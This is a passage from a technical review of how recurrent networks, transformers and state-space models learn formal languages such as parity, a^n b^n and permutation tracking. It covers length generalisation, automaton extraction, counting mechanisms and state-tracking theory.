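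White and Cotterell generated 100,000 sentences for each language, divided them into ten sets and trained an LSTM and a transformer on each set. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. The LSTM's perplexity hardly varied across the 64 languages, but the transformer's varied considerably. This variation did not match how common the word orders are in human languages. The transformer did about as well with object–verb–subject order, which is very rare, as with subject–object–verb order, which is the most common.

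Full control over the languages mattered. An earlier experiment reordered English sentences and found that recurrent networks did best with subject–verb–object order. But White and Cotterell note that it kept the English order inside phrases, which might have favoured subject–verb–object sentences.

Because the sentences match, differences in content or style cannot explain why the transformer fit some languages worse than others. The experiment does not identify which part of the transformer is responsible, because the two networks differ in far more than attention. It also measures how well the networks fit each language, not what rule they learned.

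### Longer strings

The most common test of whether a network has learned a rule is to train it on short strings and test it on long ones. In 2022, Delétang and colleagues did this with 20,910 networks and 15 tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The tasks required converting one string into another, for example by reversing it, rather than classifying strings. They scored networks by the percentage of output symbols that were correct, averaged over the test lengths, and counted 90% or more as success. They reported the best of ten random seeds because they thought this better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all.

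Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs scored 100 on parity, whereas the best transformer scored 52, about what guessing would give. None of the three could reverse a string or repeat it twice, with scores between 50 and 63. A recurrent network with a stack attached scored 100 on reversal, and one with a memory tape scored 100 on both tasks. This is roughly the order that the Chomsky hierarchy predicts, but LSTMs and transformers only partly fit this order. Both succeeded at sorting a list of small numbers, a task that is high in the hierarchy but requires only counting. The transformer also failed on several tasks at the lowest level.

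Delétang and colleagues suggest that transformers fail on long strings because their position codes take on unfamiliar values. They found that strings of 150 symbols produced first-layer activations quite unlike those from strings of 40, while strings of 50 produced similar ones. They tried five ways of handling position, including no position codes at all, and reported the best result for each task. If their explanation is right, the failures are evidence about position codes, not only about attention. Researchers have since proposed broader theories of when transformers generalise to longer strings.

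Success is also limited evidence, because a network may still fail on strings longer than 500 symbols, as Delétang and colleagues caution. To support the claim that successful networks had learned a real algorithm, they examined the hidden states of a recurrent network trained on parity. The states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current parity and the last symbol read. Two states would have been enough to compute parity, and Delétang and colleagues interpret the extra two as also tracking the parity of the zeros.

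### Prompts that break a rule

Besides varying length, researchers can make rival rules disagree by giving the network a prompt that breaks one of the language's rules. Earlier experiments showed that a transformer trained on $a^n b^n$ often balances the numbers of a's and b's even when the prompt breaks the rule that all a's come before b's. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended this test to six languages and several architectures. Each language combines two rules, and the test is whether a network still obeys one after the prompt breaks the other.

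On $a^n b^n$, the transformer produced equal numbers of a's and b's in 66 per cent of cases, the LSTM in 38 per cent and Mamba in 30 per cent. A linear model that ended every string at once scored 27.5 per cent, presumably because some prompts were already balanced, so Mamba's result is very weak evidence of a preference for equal counts. The differences between the transformer, LSTM and Mamba are informative because all three completed legal prompts perfectly or nearly so, unlike the linear model.

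On a regular language whose strings begin with b and contain an even number of a's, the LSTM did best. When the prompt began with a, it still produced an even number of a's in 86 per cent of cases, against 45 per cent for the transformer, where chance was 50. The transformer had not learned the even-number rule, since it obeyed it in only 39 per cent of cases even on legal prompts. Its score on illegal prompts therefore does not show which of two learned rules it favours, and is not evidence of a weaker bias towards the even-number rule.

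Mészáros and colleagues also followed a transformer through training on $a^n b^n$. It first gave high probability to strings with all the a's before the b's, even if the numbers of each differed, and only later favored strings with equal numbers. They argue that the network learns the order rule first because it is simpler.

### Training networks to recognise languages

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that accept or reject strings, but Delétang and colleagues trained networks to convert input strings into output strings. They did so because no general method exists for choosing a finite set of negative examples sufficient to teach a language. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that such results concern a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the Chomsky hierarchy.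 They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to decide whether a string belongs to a language, using 18 languages.

Negative examples are difficult to generate because almost any random string of brackets is unbalanced, and a network could reject most such strings without tracking nesting. Butoi and colleagues therefore generated half of their candidate negative examples at random and the other half by editing strings in the language. Each edit inserted, deleted or replaced one symbol, and most strings received only a few edits. They used an exact membership test to discard any candidate that belonged to the language.

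On balanced brackets and on repetitions of 01, the transformer had the most trouble with strings one or two edits away from a member of the language. About half of the examples are members and roughly a quarter are random strings, so a network that accepts anything resembling a member can score about 75 per cent on a bracket language without checking the brackets properly.

For each language, all networks were trained on the same 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. The main novelty was using two validation sets, one with strings of up to 40 symbols and the other with strings of up to 80. A validation set affects the weights only indirectly, by determining when the learning rate falls, when training stops and which version of the network is kept. With the shorter set, nothing in the process indicates how to treat longer strings, so performance on them reflects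 the network's inductive bias. The longer set favours networks that handle longer strings, so it better shows whether training can reach the right solution at all.

Butoi and colleagues trained 40 networks of each architecture for each language and validation set, ten with each of four objectives. The simplest objective was to classify whether a string belongs to the language. The others added predicting the next symbol, listing the symbols that could legally come next, or both. No objective was best in every case. For example, listing the legal next symbols was crucial for the simple recurrent network on Even Pairs, but predicting the next symbol made the LSTM worse at parity.

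Each cell in the table below gives two accuracies. The first is from the preference test, which used short validation strings, and is the mean for ten networks trained with the best objective for that language. The second is the accuracy of the best of all 40 networks trained with long validation strings.

| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs (first and last symbols match) | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 |
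| First (begins with 1) | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 |
| Majority | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Parity | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Repeat 01 (01 any number of times) | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Two bracket types, depth at most 3 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
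| Marked Copy (a word, #, the same word) | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.95 |

On the preference test, the transformer beat both recurrent architectures only on Even Pairs, First and Majority. Only its advantage on Even Pairs was large, because its lead over the LSTM on First and Majority was smaller than the spread between runs. The simple recurrent network's results show most clearly why the two tests need to be separate. Its best network solved Even Pairs perfectly, but the average on the preference test was only 0.60, so training could reach the solution but usually didn't.

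For most languages, however, ranking the architectures by how readily they generalised correctly gave the same order as ranking them by their best network's score. Butoi and colleagues call the best score a measure of expressivity, but it is only a lower limit on what an architecture could do with suitable weights. Theorists have constructed a transformer that recognises brackets of limited depth, yet the best trained transformer reached only 0.82 on such a language.

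Some of Delétang and colleagues' results changed when Butoi and colleagues had networks recognize strings instead of converting them. The transformer still failed at parity, but it now did better than the recurrent networks on Even Pairs, where it had done worse. Another task involves finding the final position after a series of moves around a ring of five positions. Recurrent networks were perfect when they only had to output the position, but none scored above 0.93 when they had to judge a string containing the moves and a proposed answer. Their mistakes were on strings that had the right format but ended with the wrong position. The change of task may not explain all these differences, because Butoi and colleagues also used more layers and other settings.

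To make the comparison fair, Butoi and colleagues gave every network five layers and about 64,000 adjustable weights. Networks with the same number of weights can still differ in other ways. For example, an LSTM needs several times as many weights per hidden unit as a simple recurrent network, so its state has fewer units. Larger networks did not do better in most cases, which makes it less likely that size explains the results. The researchers also drew the learning rate and the number of strings per training step at random for each run. This avoids tuning one architecture more carefully than another, but an architecture that works only within a narrow range of settings will do worse on average.

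Researchers also choose how to sample the training strings. For regular languages, Butoi and colleagues pick a length and then generate a member from a version of the automaton that gives every available step from a state the same probability. An earlier benchmark, MLRegTest, instead makes all members of a given length equally likely. The language is the same either way, but the frequencies of its strings differ. Wilson and Frank's experiment with string lengths showed that changing string frequencies can reverse a network's preference.

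### Controlling how often a pattern occurs

Sampling creates a further problem when researchers ask how much data a network needs for a particular task. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* gives the example of a finite automaton that chooses each step at random with fixed probabilities. One branch produces strings of a's, and the other produces strings that begin with b and have an odd number of b's, a form of parity. Suppose the automaton rarely enters the parity branch, and a network trained on its strings does badly at parity. The network may have seen too few examples, or parity may be hard for its architecture. Changing the probability of entering the branch changes the number of parity examples, but it also changes the typical length of the strings, which could affect performance too.

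The usual approach is to vary the automaton's probabilities, generate a set of strings from each version, count how often the pattern of interest occurs and compare this number with the network's error. If $M$ is the error, $D$ the training set and $P$ the collection of training sets with the chosen number of occurrences, this approach estimates the first of these two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid D \in P] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[M \mid \mathrm{do}(D \in P)]$$

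The first average gives more weight to automata that tend to produce such training sets, and these automata may be unusually easy or hard to learn. For the second, the experimenter forces every automaton to produce the chosen number, so the mix of automata doesn't depend on that number.

Generating strings until they happen to contain the required number of occurrences would usually take far too long. The paper instead replaces each probability in the automaton with a list whose entries correspond to zero occurrences, one occurrence, two and so on. A step with probability ½ becomes (0, ½, 0, …) if it counts as an occurrence and (½, 0, 0, …) if it does not. Multiplying two lists adds their occurrences, so two counted steps in a row give (0, 0, ¼, …). Adding the lists for all paths gives the probability of each number of occurrences. The sampler uses these probabilities to divide the required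 total among the strings, then builds each string step by step so that it contains its share. Butoi and colleagues used an earlier version of this method to control the length of strings.

The two approaches can give opposite results. In one experiment with random automata of 50 states, the usual approach suggested that networks became worse at predicting a symbol as it grew more common, up to about 250 occurrences in the training set. When the experimenters set the number of occurrences themselves, the error fell as the symbol became more common. The usual approach had suggested otherwise because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn. In another experiment, the experimenters kept the layout of a 40-state automaton fixed and varied only its probabilities. The two estimates still differed at most states, and at some by about a factor of ten.

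This problem mainly affects comparisons between tasks or amounts of data. If two architectures learn from the same strings, neither gets better data, though a quirk of sampling may still suit one more than the other. On the parity branch, the difference between architectures remained when the experimenters controlled the number of occurrences. As that number rose, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's dropped to about a tenth of the transformer's.

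However, the paper tests each architecture at only one size and without tuning, and it explicitly makes no general claim about LSTMs or transformers. Even with the data controlled, replacing an LSTM with a transformer changes several things at once, removing the running state and adding attention and position codes. To attribute the gap on parity to any one of these changes, researchers need either an experiment that makes only that change or an argument about how that change affects what the network can compute.

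## Recurrent networks: one state updated at each symbol

After reading a prefix $u$, a recurrent network keeps only its hidden state $h(u)$, so two prefixes with the same hidden state get the same answer whatever follows:

$$h(u) = h(v) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{output}(uw) = \text{output}(vw) \quad \text{for every continuation } w$$

If some continuation puts one prefix in the language but not the other, an accurate network must give the two prefixes different hidden states. In parity, 1 and 100 can share a state because no continuation separates them, but 1 and 11 cannot. In $a^n b^n$, the prefixes aaa and aaaa need different states because bbb completes only the first, and the same argument applies to any two different numbers of a's. For a regular language, the groups of prefixes that no continuation separates correspond exactly to the states of the smallest deterministic automaton (the Myhill–Nerode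 theorem).

This sets a minimum on what the hidden state must hold. A network could hold more, such as a copy of everything read so far, but copying is awkward because the network applies the same weights at every step. One fixed operation would have to put each new symbol in a different place, and the vector would soon run out of room. An automaton's rule suits a repeated update much better. For parity, the network has only four cases to learn (two states, two symbols), and a string of twenty digits usually contains each of them several times.

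*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite-precision numbers recognise exactly the regular languages. One direction holds because any network with finitely many possible hidden vectors is a finite automaton. This is less informative than it sounds, because fifty 32-bit numbers allow $2^{1600}$ vectors, and an automaton of that size could be a lookup table. For the other direction, the paper builds a network from a given automaton, using one hidden unit for every pair of a state and a symbol.

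Parity shows why one vector per state may not be enough. Suppose a simple recurrent network used only two hidden vectors, $h_E$ for even and $h_O$ for odd, and that $h_O$ is larger in component $i$. Reading a 0 must leave both vectors as they are. Because tanh is an increasing function, this requires

$$(W_h h_O)_i > (W_h h_E)_i$$

Reading a 1 must swap the two vectors, which requires the opposite inequality. The two inequalities cannot both hold, so the network needs at least one more vector. This helps explain why Delétang and colleagues found more than two clusters of hidden states in a network trained on parity, but not why they found four, since three vectors can be enough.

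### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Researchers first tried to recover automata by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions, treating each region as a state and following the transitions between them. Some cut the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals, and others grouped observed vectors with a clustering algorithm. Both approaches fix the regions in advance. Regions that are too large merge different states, while a fine grid is unmanageable because even two intervals per unit give a network of 50 units $2^{50}$ regions.

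Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, refine the regions only when a particular string shows that they are too coarse. They rely on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails. Here the trained network is the teacher. For a network trained on parity, the procedure goes as follows:

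1. L\* submits short strings. The network rejects the empty string and accepts 1, so these two prefixes need different states. It rejects 0 and 11 and accepts 10, so reading one more symbol leads back to a state already in the table. L\* now proposes an automaton with two states.
2. To check the proposal, the method explores the network's hidden vectors, starting with those that the shortest strings produce. At first it puts all vectors in one region. It runs the proposed automaton on the same strings in parallel.
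3. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to revise the proposal.
4. If one region contains vectors that the automaton assigns to two different states, either the automaton or the region is at fault. Some continuation separates the two states, because L\* always proposes the smallest automaton for its language. The method adds this continuation to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either, the method has found a counterexample. If the network agrees on both, the region was too coarse, and a small classifier splits it.
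5. Exploration then starts again with the new regions. The procedure stops when it finds no more conflicts or reaches a time limit.

In the parity example, the single starting region holds the vectors for the empty string and for 1, which the automaton places in different states. The network classifies both strings as the automaton does, so the method splits the region. Every counterexample is a real disagreement between the network and the automaton, and every state in the final automaton is required by some string. However, the two may still disagree on some strings even when the method finds no conflicts. The method also needs one accepted and one rejected string at the start, and a fine first split, to keep it from settling too early on a trivial automaton.

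Weiss and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs and on networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates but no separate memory cell. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and the method recovered the exact target automaton for 36 of them within 30 seconds. Where they tried the older grid method, it had not produced a complete automaton after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

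The method also found errors in networks that had looked perfect. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. A GRU network trained on balanced brackets accepted an unbalanced string, which the method found after the extraction had reached a nesting depth of eight. Checking random strings found neither error. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were "annoyingly frequent", which weakens the claim that training reliably leads a recurrent network to the intended automaton.

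An extracted automaton is mainly evidence about the function a network computes, not about its mechanism. L\* builds each proposed automaton from the network's outputs and uses the hidden vectors only to search for counterexamples. For the bracket networks, each new counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton. No finite automaton can handle unlimited depth, so the network itself might have been counting even though the automaton added levels one at a time.

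### Decoding automaton states from hidden vectors

One can test whether the hidden vectors themselves are organised like an automaton by running the network and the known automaton on the same strings and training a probe to predict the automaton's state from the network's vector. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *Representing Formal Languages* for about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. Linear probes were as accurate as nonlinear ones, but neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy was lower for larger automata.

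Michalenko and colleagues then merged the automaton's states two at a time, each time choosing the pair whose merger most improved the probe's accuracy. After relatively few mergers, a linear probe reached 90 per cent accuracy. Fewer categories always make prediction easier, so they also tried merging states at random, which took more mergers to reach the same accuracy. They also measured how well the probe's predictions followed the automaton's transitions, with similar results.

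The states that merged often had similar roles. For a simplified email format, the first two to merge were states in which the automaton reads a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. For a date format, the merged states stood for the same position in the string. Michalenko and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned an abstraction of the automaton.

But a network that classifies every string correctly cannot merge two states of the smallest automaton, because some continuation is accepted from one state and rejected from the other. Either the networks kept those states separate in a way that even the nonlinear probes missed, or they would misclassify certain strings. The second explanation is plausible because an automaton with merged states usually accepts some strings outside the language. Each network learned from only about 1,000 examples, and the non-members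 among them were members with swapped or shuffled characters. If a merger would have caused errors on few of these non-members, training would have done little to prevent it. The coarser states may then be due as much to the data as to recurrence.

### Counting in LSTMs and GRUs

To recognise $a^n b^n$, a network needs a counter, and whether it can have one depends on a detail of its gates. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compare the LSTM with the GRU, whose update is

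$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ between −1 and 1. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, so it can never leave the range from −1 to 1. In the LSTM, the gates for the old value and the new one can both be close to 1 at once, which reduces the cell update to

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t$$

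If the candidate is +1 for each a and −1 for each b, the cell takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on aaabbb.

A GRU could fit a count into its limited range by taking very small steps, but its gates would need precise intermediate values. The simple recurrent network has the same problem, because tanh keeps its state between −1 and 1. The LSTM's gates only need to be near their extremes, where small errors in the weights hardly matter. An LSTM loses its counter if its input and forget gates are tied so that they always sum to 1. Changing only this connection identifies the part of the architecture responsible for counting more precisely than comparing whole networks does. A fixed number of bits limits LSTMs too, but a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.7 million.

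Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten hidden dimensions, on $a^n b^n$ with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM remained accurate up to $n = 256$, but the GRU already accepted strings with one b too many at $n = 39$, well within its training range. An LSTM trained on $a^n b^n c^n$ with $n$ up to 50 was accurate up to $n = 100$.

Plots of the LSTM's cells showed particular dimensions rising and falling with the count, two of them for the language with three symbols. The GRU's activations had no such clear pattern. The LSTM failed on longer strings because its gates were not fully open. A cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b slowly drifts away from the correct total. The plots support a counting mechanism, but the experiment did not test whether changing a cell's value would change the answer. It also describes individual networks, so it does not show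 how often training finds a counter. Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured such a rate on a related task, with 100 runs per architecture, and found that LSTMs could learn to count from one sufficiently long example.

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested more architectures on counting beyond the numbers seen in training. A network can pass this test if it has learned to add one, but not if it has only memorised the training numbers. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues' summary, traditional recurrent networks generalised naturally, but transformers and state-space models struggled. This need not conflict with the limits on GRUs and simple recurrent networks, because counting somewhat further than in training does not require an unlimited counter. The poor results of state-space models are more surprising, since they also carry a state from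 symbol to symbol.

### How much data state tracking requires

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked how much data a network needs when the test strings have the same lengths as the training strings. Their main task is to add a sequence of numbers modulo $m$:

$$y = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \right) \bmod m, \qquad x_i \in \{0, 1, \dots, m-1\}$$

With $m = 2$ this is parity. They also used the composition of permutations of five objects. For each setting they searched for $N^*$, the smallest number of training sequences that is enough to learn the task:

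$$N^* = \min \left\{ N : \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\phi; \mathcal{D}_N) \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_N$ is a training set of $N$ sequences, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the error score on unseen sequences, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. $\Phi$ contains 15 configurations, with five random seeds for each of three learning rates. Only one of the 15 has to succeed, so $N^*$ reflects the best run rather than the typical one. The search covered moduli from 2 to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30, and took more than 200,000 training runs.

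The supervision also varied. Suppose the task is to add the numbers in the sequence 2 1 0 3 4 modulo 5. Under outcome supervision, the network learns only from the final answer, 0. With chain of thought, it reads the whole sequence and then writes out the running totals 2 3 3 1 0. In the step-aligned format, it gives each running total as soon as it reads the corresponding number.

The next table gives $N^*$ for sequences of 2 to 20 numbers, with all lengths equally common. The dense state-space model has a full matrix for each input symbol and multiplies the hidden state by that matrix when the symbol arrives.

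| Task and supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, final answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Parity, chain of thought | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| Parity, step-aligned | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Modulo 5, chain of thought | 1,700 | 68,100 | not learned |
| Modulo 5, step-aligned | 2,000,000 | 80 | 10 |

The recurrent networks did best with step-aligned supervision, which gives the correct state at the moment the network has to update its own. The dense model learned addition modulo 5 from ten sequences, which contain about 110 labelled steps on average. The task has 25 combinations of state and symbol, so the model saw each one only four or five times. That is close to what one would expect from a learner that fills in an automaton's transition table.

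Changing from chain of thought to step-aligned supervision raised the transformer's requirement at modulus 5 more than a thousandfold. With chain of thought, the transformer's own output supplies the missing recurrence, because it can compute each running total from the last one it wrote and one more input. With the step-aligned format, it must compute each total from the inputs in a fixed number of layers. Chain of thought is a poor fit for recurrent networks because they must finish reading before they write the first total, and by then their hidden state has to contain the whole sequence.

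The transformer needed far less data than the recurrent networks when all used chain of thought. In some settings, it also needed less data when each architecture had its best format. For addition modulo 100 on sequences of exactly 30 numbers, the transformer with chain of thought needed 1,600 sequences, while the LSTM with step-aligned supervision needed 23,700. The advantage of recurrence is clearest when sequence lengths vary or training includes no intermediate steps.

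The networks also differed in depth and width. The transformer had six layers of width 256, the LSTM had one layer of width 768, and the dense model had one layer of width 256. By the standard formulas, the LSTM and the transformer each have about 4.7 million weights, not counting embeddings, so the LSTM's advantage does not come from having more weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues found similar trends with smaller versions. An LSTM of width 256 needed 70 sequences to learn step-aligned addition modulo 5 at lengths up to 20, and a two-layer transformer did not learn it.

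### Whether one solution serves all lengths

If a network reuses one update at every step, practice on short sequences should help with long ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency towards such solutions an "induction bias", by analogy with the step in a mathematical proof that extends a result from $n$ to $n+1$. To measure it, they compared one network that learns all lengths together with separate networks for each length. The sharing factor is

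$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N^*_n}{N^*_{\text{joint}}}$$

where $N^*_n$ is the requirement for length $n$ alone and $N^*_{\text{joint}}$ is the requirement for all lengths up to $L$. A value well above 1 means that data from one length help with others. At about 1, learning the lengths together is no cheaper than learning them separately, and below 1 it is more expensive.

For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the LSTM and the dense model had factors well above 1 under outcome and step-aligned supervision, and about 1 with chain of thought. The transformer's factor was about 1 or below in every format. With chain of thought, its most efficient format, the factor was only 0.28, so a single transformer needed about three and a half times as much data as nine separate ones combined. The pattern was the same for permutations of five objects and for transformers modelled on the more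 recent Llama 3 and Pythia designs.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length and that these solutions can interfere with one another. However, the factor measures only how much data the network needs, and it can fall below 1 without interference. Suppose a network learns each length independently and every length is equally common in the joint data. The data set must then be large enough to include sufficient examples of the hardest length, so it includes more examples of the easier lengths than the network needs. This surplus could lower the transformer's factor in the step-aligned format, where the transformer needed 528 sequences at length 5 and 3,900 at length 10. The surplus explains little with chain of thought, where the transformer needed about 30 sequences at both lengths.

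The low factor with chain of thought may also reflect the difficulty of finding the right input. To write the $k$-th total, the transformer has to look back to the $k$-th number, and the distance to it depends on the length of the sequence, so it is constant only when the length is fixed. If this is the main difficulty, the low factor reflects how transformers locate symbols more than how they track states. Deciding between these explanations would require looking inside the networks. Other researchers have looked inside transformers and found that they track states with parallel algorithms.

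High sharing factors coincided with length generalisation. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the transformer performed at about chance in every setting. The recurrent networks with step-aligned supervision were almost always perfect, except for the LSTM at large moduli when it was trained on short sequences first. With chain of thought, the recurrent networks were also near chance. A recurrent architecture therefore does not guarantee a reusable solution, because the data format can prevent training from finding one.

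### State-space models and the range of possible updates

LSTMs and transformers differ in many ways at once. State-space models allow a narrower comparison, because designers can keep the running state and change only the matrix $A_t$ that updates it. A state consisting of a single number is enough for parity. It starts at $h_0 = 1$, and each symbol multiplies it:

$$h_t = a(x_t)\, h_{t-1}, \qquad a(0) = +1, \quad a(1) = -1$$

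On 1011 the state goes through −1, −1, +1 and −1. A negative final value means an odd number of ones. This solution depends on two properties of the multiplier. It must vary with the input, since a constant −1 would flip the state at zeros as well as at ones. It must also be able to take negative values. Suppose the update for a 1 is $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b$ with $a \ge 0$. During a run of ones,

$$h_{t+1} - h_t = a\,(h_t - h_{t-1})$$

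so the state always moves in the same direction and cannot alternate between two values. It could still count the ones, but a later layer would then have to tell odd totals from even ones, however large they became.

For larger states, the eigenvalues of the matrix take the place of the multiplier. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it leaves on the same line, and a negative one reverses the vector. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues cannot recognise parity. Their remedy is easy to see in DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design whose update matrix is $I - \beta k k^\top$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the vector $k$ of length 1 and the number $\beta$ both depend on the input. The eigenvalues are 1 and $1 - \beta$,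 so they are never negative if $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Allowing $\beta$ to go up to 2 extends their range to −1. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two limits give

$$\beta = 1: \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2: \;\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix replaces two entries of the state with their average, which loses the difference between them, while the second swaps them. Any permutation is a series of swaps. With the wider range and no other change to the architecture, this kind of network can express every state-tracking task with finitely many states, according to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026).

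The same paper shows that the rule against non-negative eigenvalues is less strict in practice. Grazzi and colleagues' proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. With suitable rounding, a network without negative eigenvalues can recognise strings of a's of even length, which also requires alternating between two states. In the paper's experiments, such networks succeeded on tasks where a variable's new value depends on its old one, as in repeated addition modulo a number, although the earlier proof had suggested they would fail.

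Permutations of five objects impose a different limit, because their order matters. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, study models in which $A_t$ is either the same for every input, as in S4, or diagonal, as in Mamba. Unrolling the update of such a model gives

$$h_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( A_n A_{n-1} \cdots A_{j+1} \right) B_j x_j$$

If the matrix never changes, each product is a power of it. If the matrices are diagonal, each product reduces to ordinary multiplication of numbers, in which order doesn't matter. Fixed-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product for inputs of any length, provided that their gates can test whether at least a given number of inputs are on. Merrill and colleagues prove that such circuits can therefore simulate these models with any fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity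 theory is true, these circuits cannot compose permutations of five objects. They can compute parity, so this theorem does not explain failures on parity.

A full matrix that depends on the input removes the limit. The matrix can contain an automaton's transition table for the current symbol, so multiplying the state by the matrix carries out the transition. Such a model can still be computed with an associative scan.

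Merrill and colleagues tested these predictions on three state-tracking tasks with 60 states each. The first used the 60 permutations of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps, where the order of the inputs matters. Order also matters in the second task, but the fixed-depth circuits can solve it. The third was addition modulo 60, where order does not matter. They supplied the correct state at every step and recorded how many layers each architecture needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. A simple recurrent network and a version of S4 with input-dependent full matrices solved all three tasks with one layer, however long the sequences. On the two tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, though S4 and Mamba never needed more than the transformer.

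The theorem does not imply that the second task needs extra layers. Either the circuits can do things that these networks cannot, or a solution with few layers exists and training fails to find it. The comparison with S4 changed the initialisation as well as the matrix. Merrill and colleagues initialised the full matrices close to the identity so that the state would tend to persist from the start of training, and this initialisation may explain part of the model's success.

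These limits bear on Ebrahimi and colleagues' explanation for the efficiency of recurrent networks. Mamba also updates a state at each symbol, yet its sharing factors on addition modulo 5 were only slightly higher than the transformer's with outcome and step-aligned supervision, and about as poor as the transformer's with chain of thought. Mamba's update matrices are diagonal, and their entries are always positive because it computes them as exponentials of real numbers. A running state seems to favour automaton-like solutions only if the architecture makes the automaton's transitions easy to express as a single update.

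## Transformers: combining symbols in parallel

Every layer of a transformer can access the whole prefix, but the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the network can take. If each layer applied the update for one symbol, a twelve-layer network could process only the first twelve symbols.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked how such a shallow network can follow a finite automaton through a long string. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the string. A limit on depth alone would allow useless solutions, such as a shallow network that stores the answer to every possible string, which would take $2^{100}$ entries for strings of 100 binary digits. They therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the length of the string and the size of the automaton.

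### Composing the updates themselves

Each symbol determines a function from states to states. In parity, 0 leaves both states alone and 1 exchanges them. Composing such functions is associative:

$$((f_1 f_2) f_3) f_4 = (f_1 f_2)(f_3 f_4)$$

$f_1 f_2$ means applying $f_1$ and then $f_2$. A network can therefore combine the third and fourth updates before it computes the state they apply to. This is the associative scan that also makes state-space models fast. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton this way, with depth proportional to $\log T$ for strings of length $T$. The length of the vectors must be proportional to the number of states, and the width of the feed-forward networks must be proportional to the square of that number.

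Take three objects in the order ABC, and name each permutation after the row it makes out of ABC. BAC swaps the objects in the first two places, ACB those in the last two and CBA the outer two. BCA moves every object one place to the left, with the first going to the end. Suppose the input is BAC, ACB, BCA, CBA. Applied one at a time, these take the objects from ABC to BAC, BCA, CAB and finally BAC. A transformer can reach the same answers in two layers:

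| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | BAC | ACB | BCA | CBA |
| After layer 1 | BAC | BCA | CBA | ACB |
| After layer 2 | BAC | BCA | CAB | BAC |

In layer 1, each position attends to its left neighbour and composes the neighbour's permutation with its own. At position 4, BCA followed by CBA turns ABC into BCA and then ACB. In layer 2, each position attends two places back. Position 4 fetches BCA from position 2 and applies its own ACB to it, which swaps the last two objects and gives BAC. The bottom row matches the arrangements from the step-by-step calculation.

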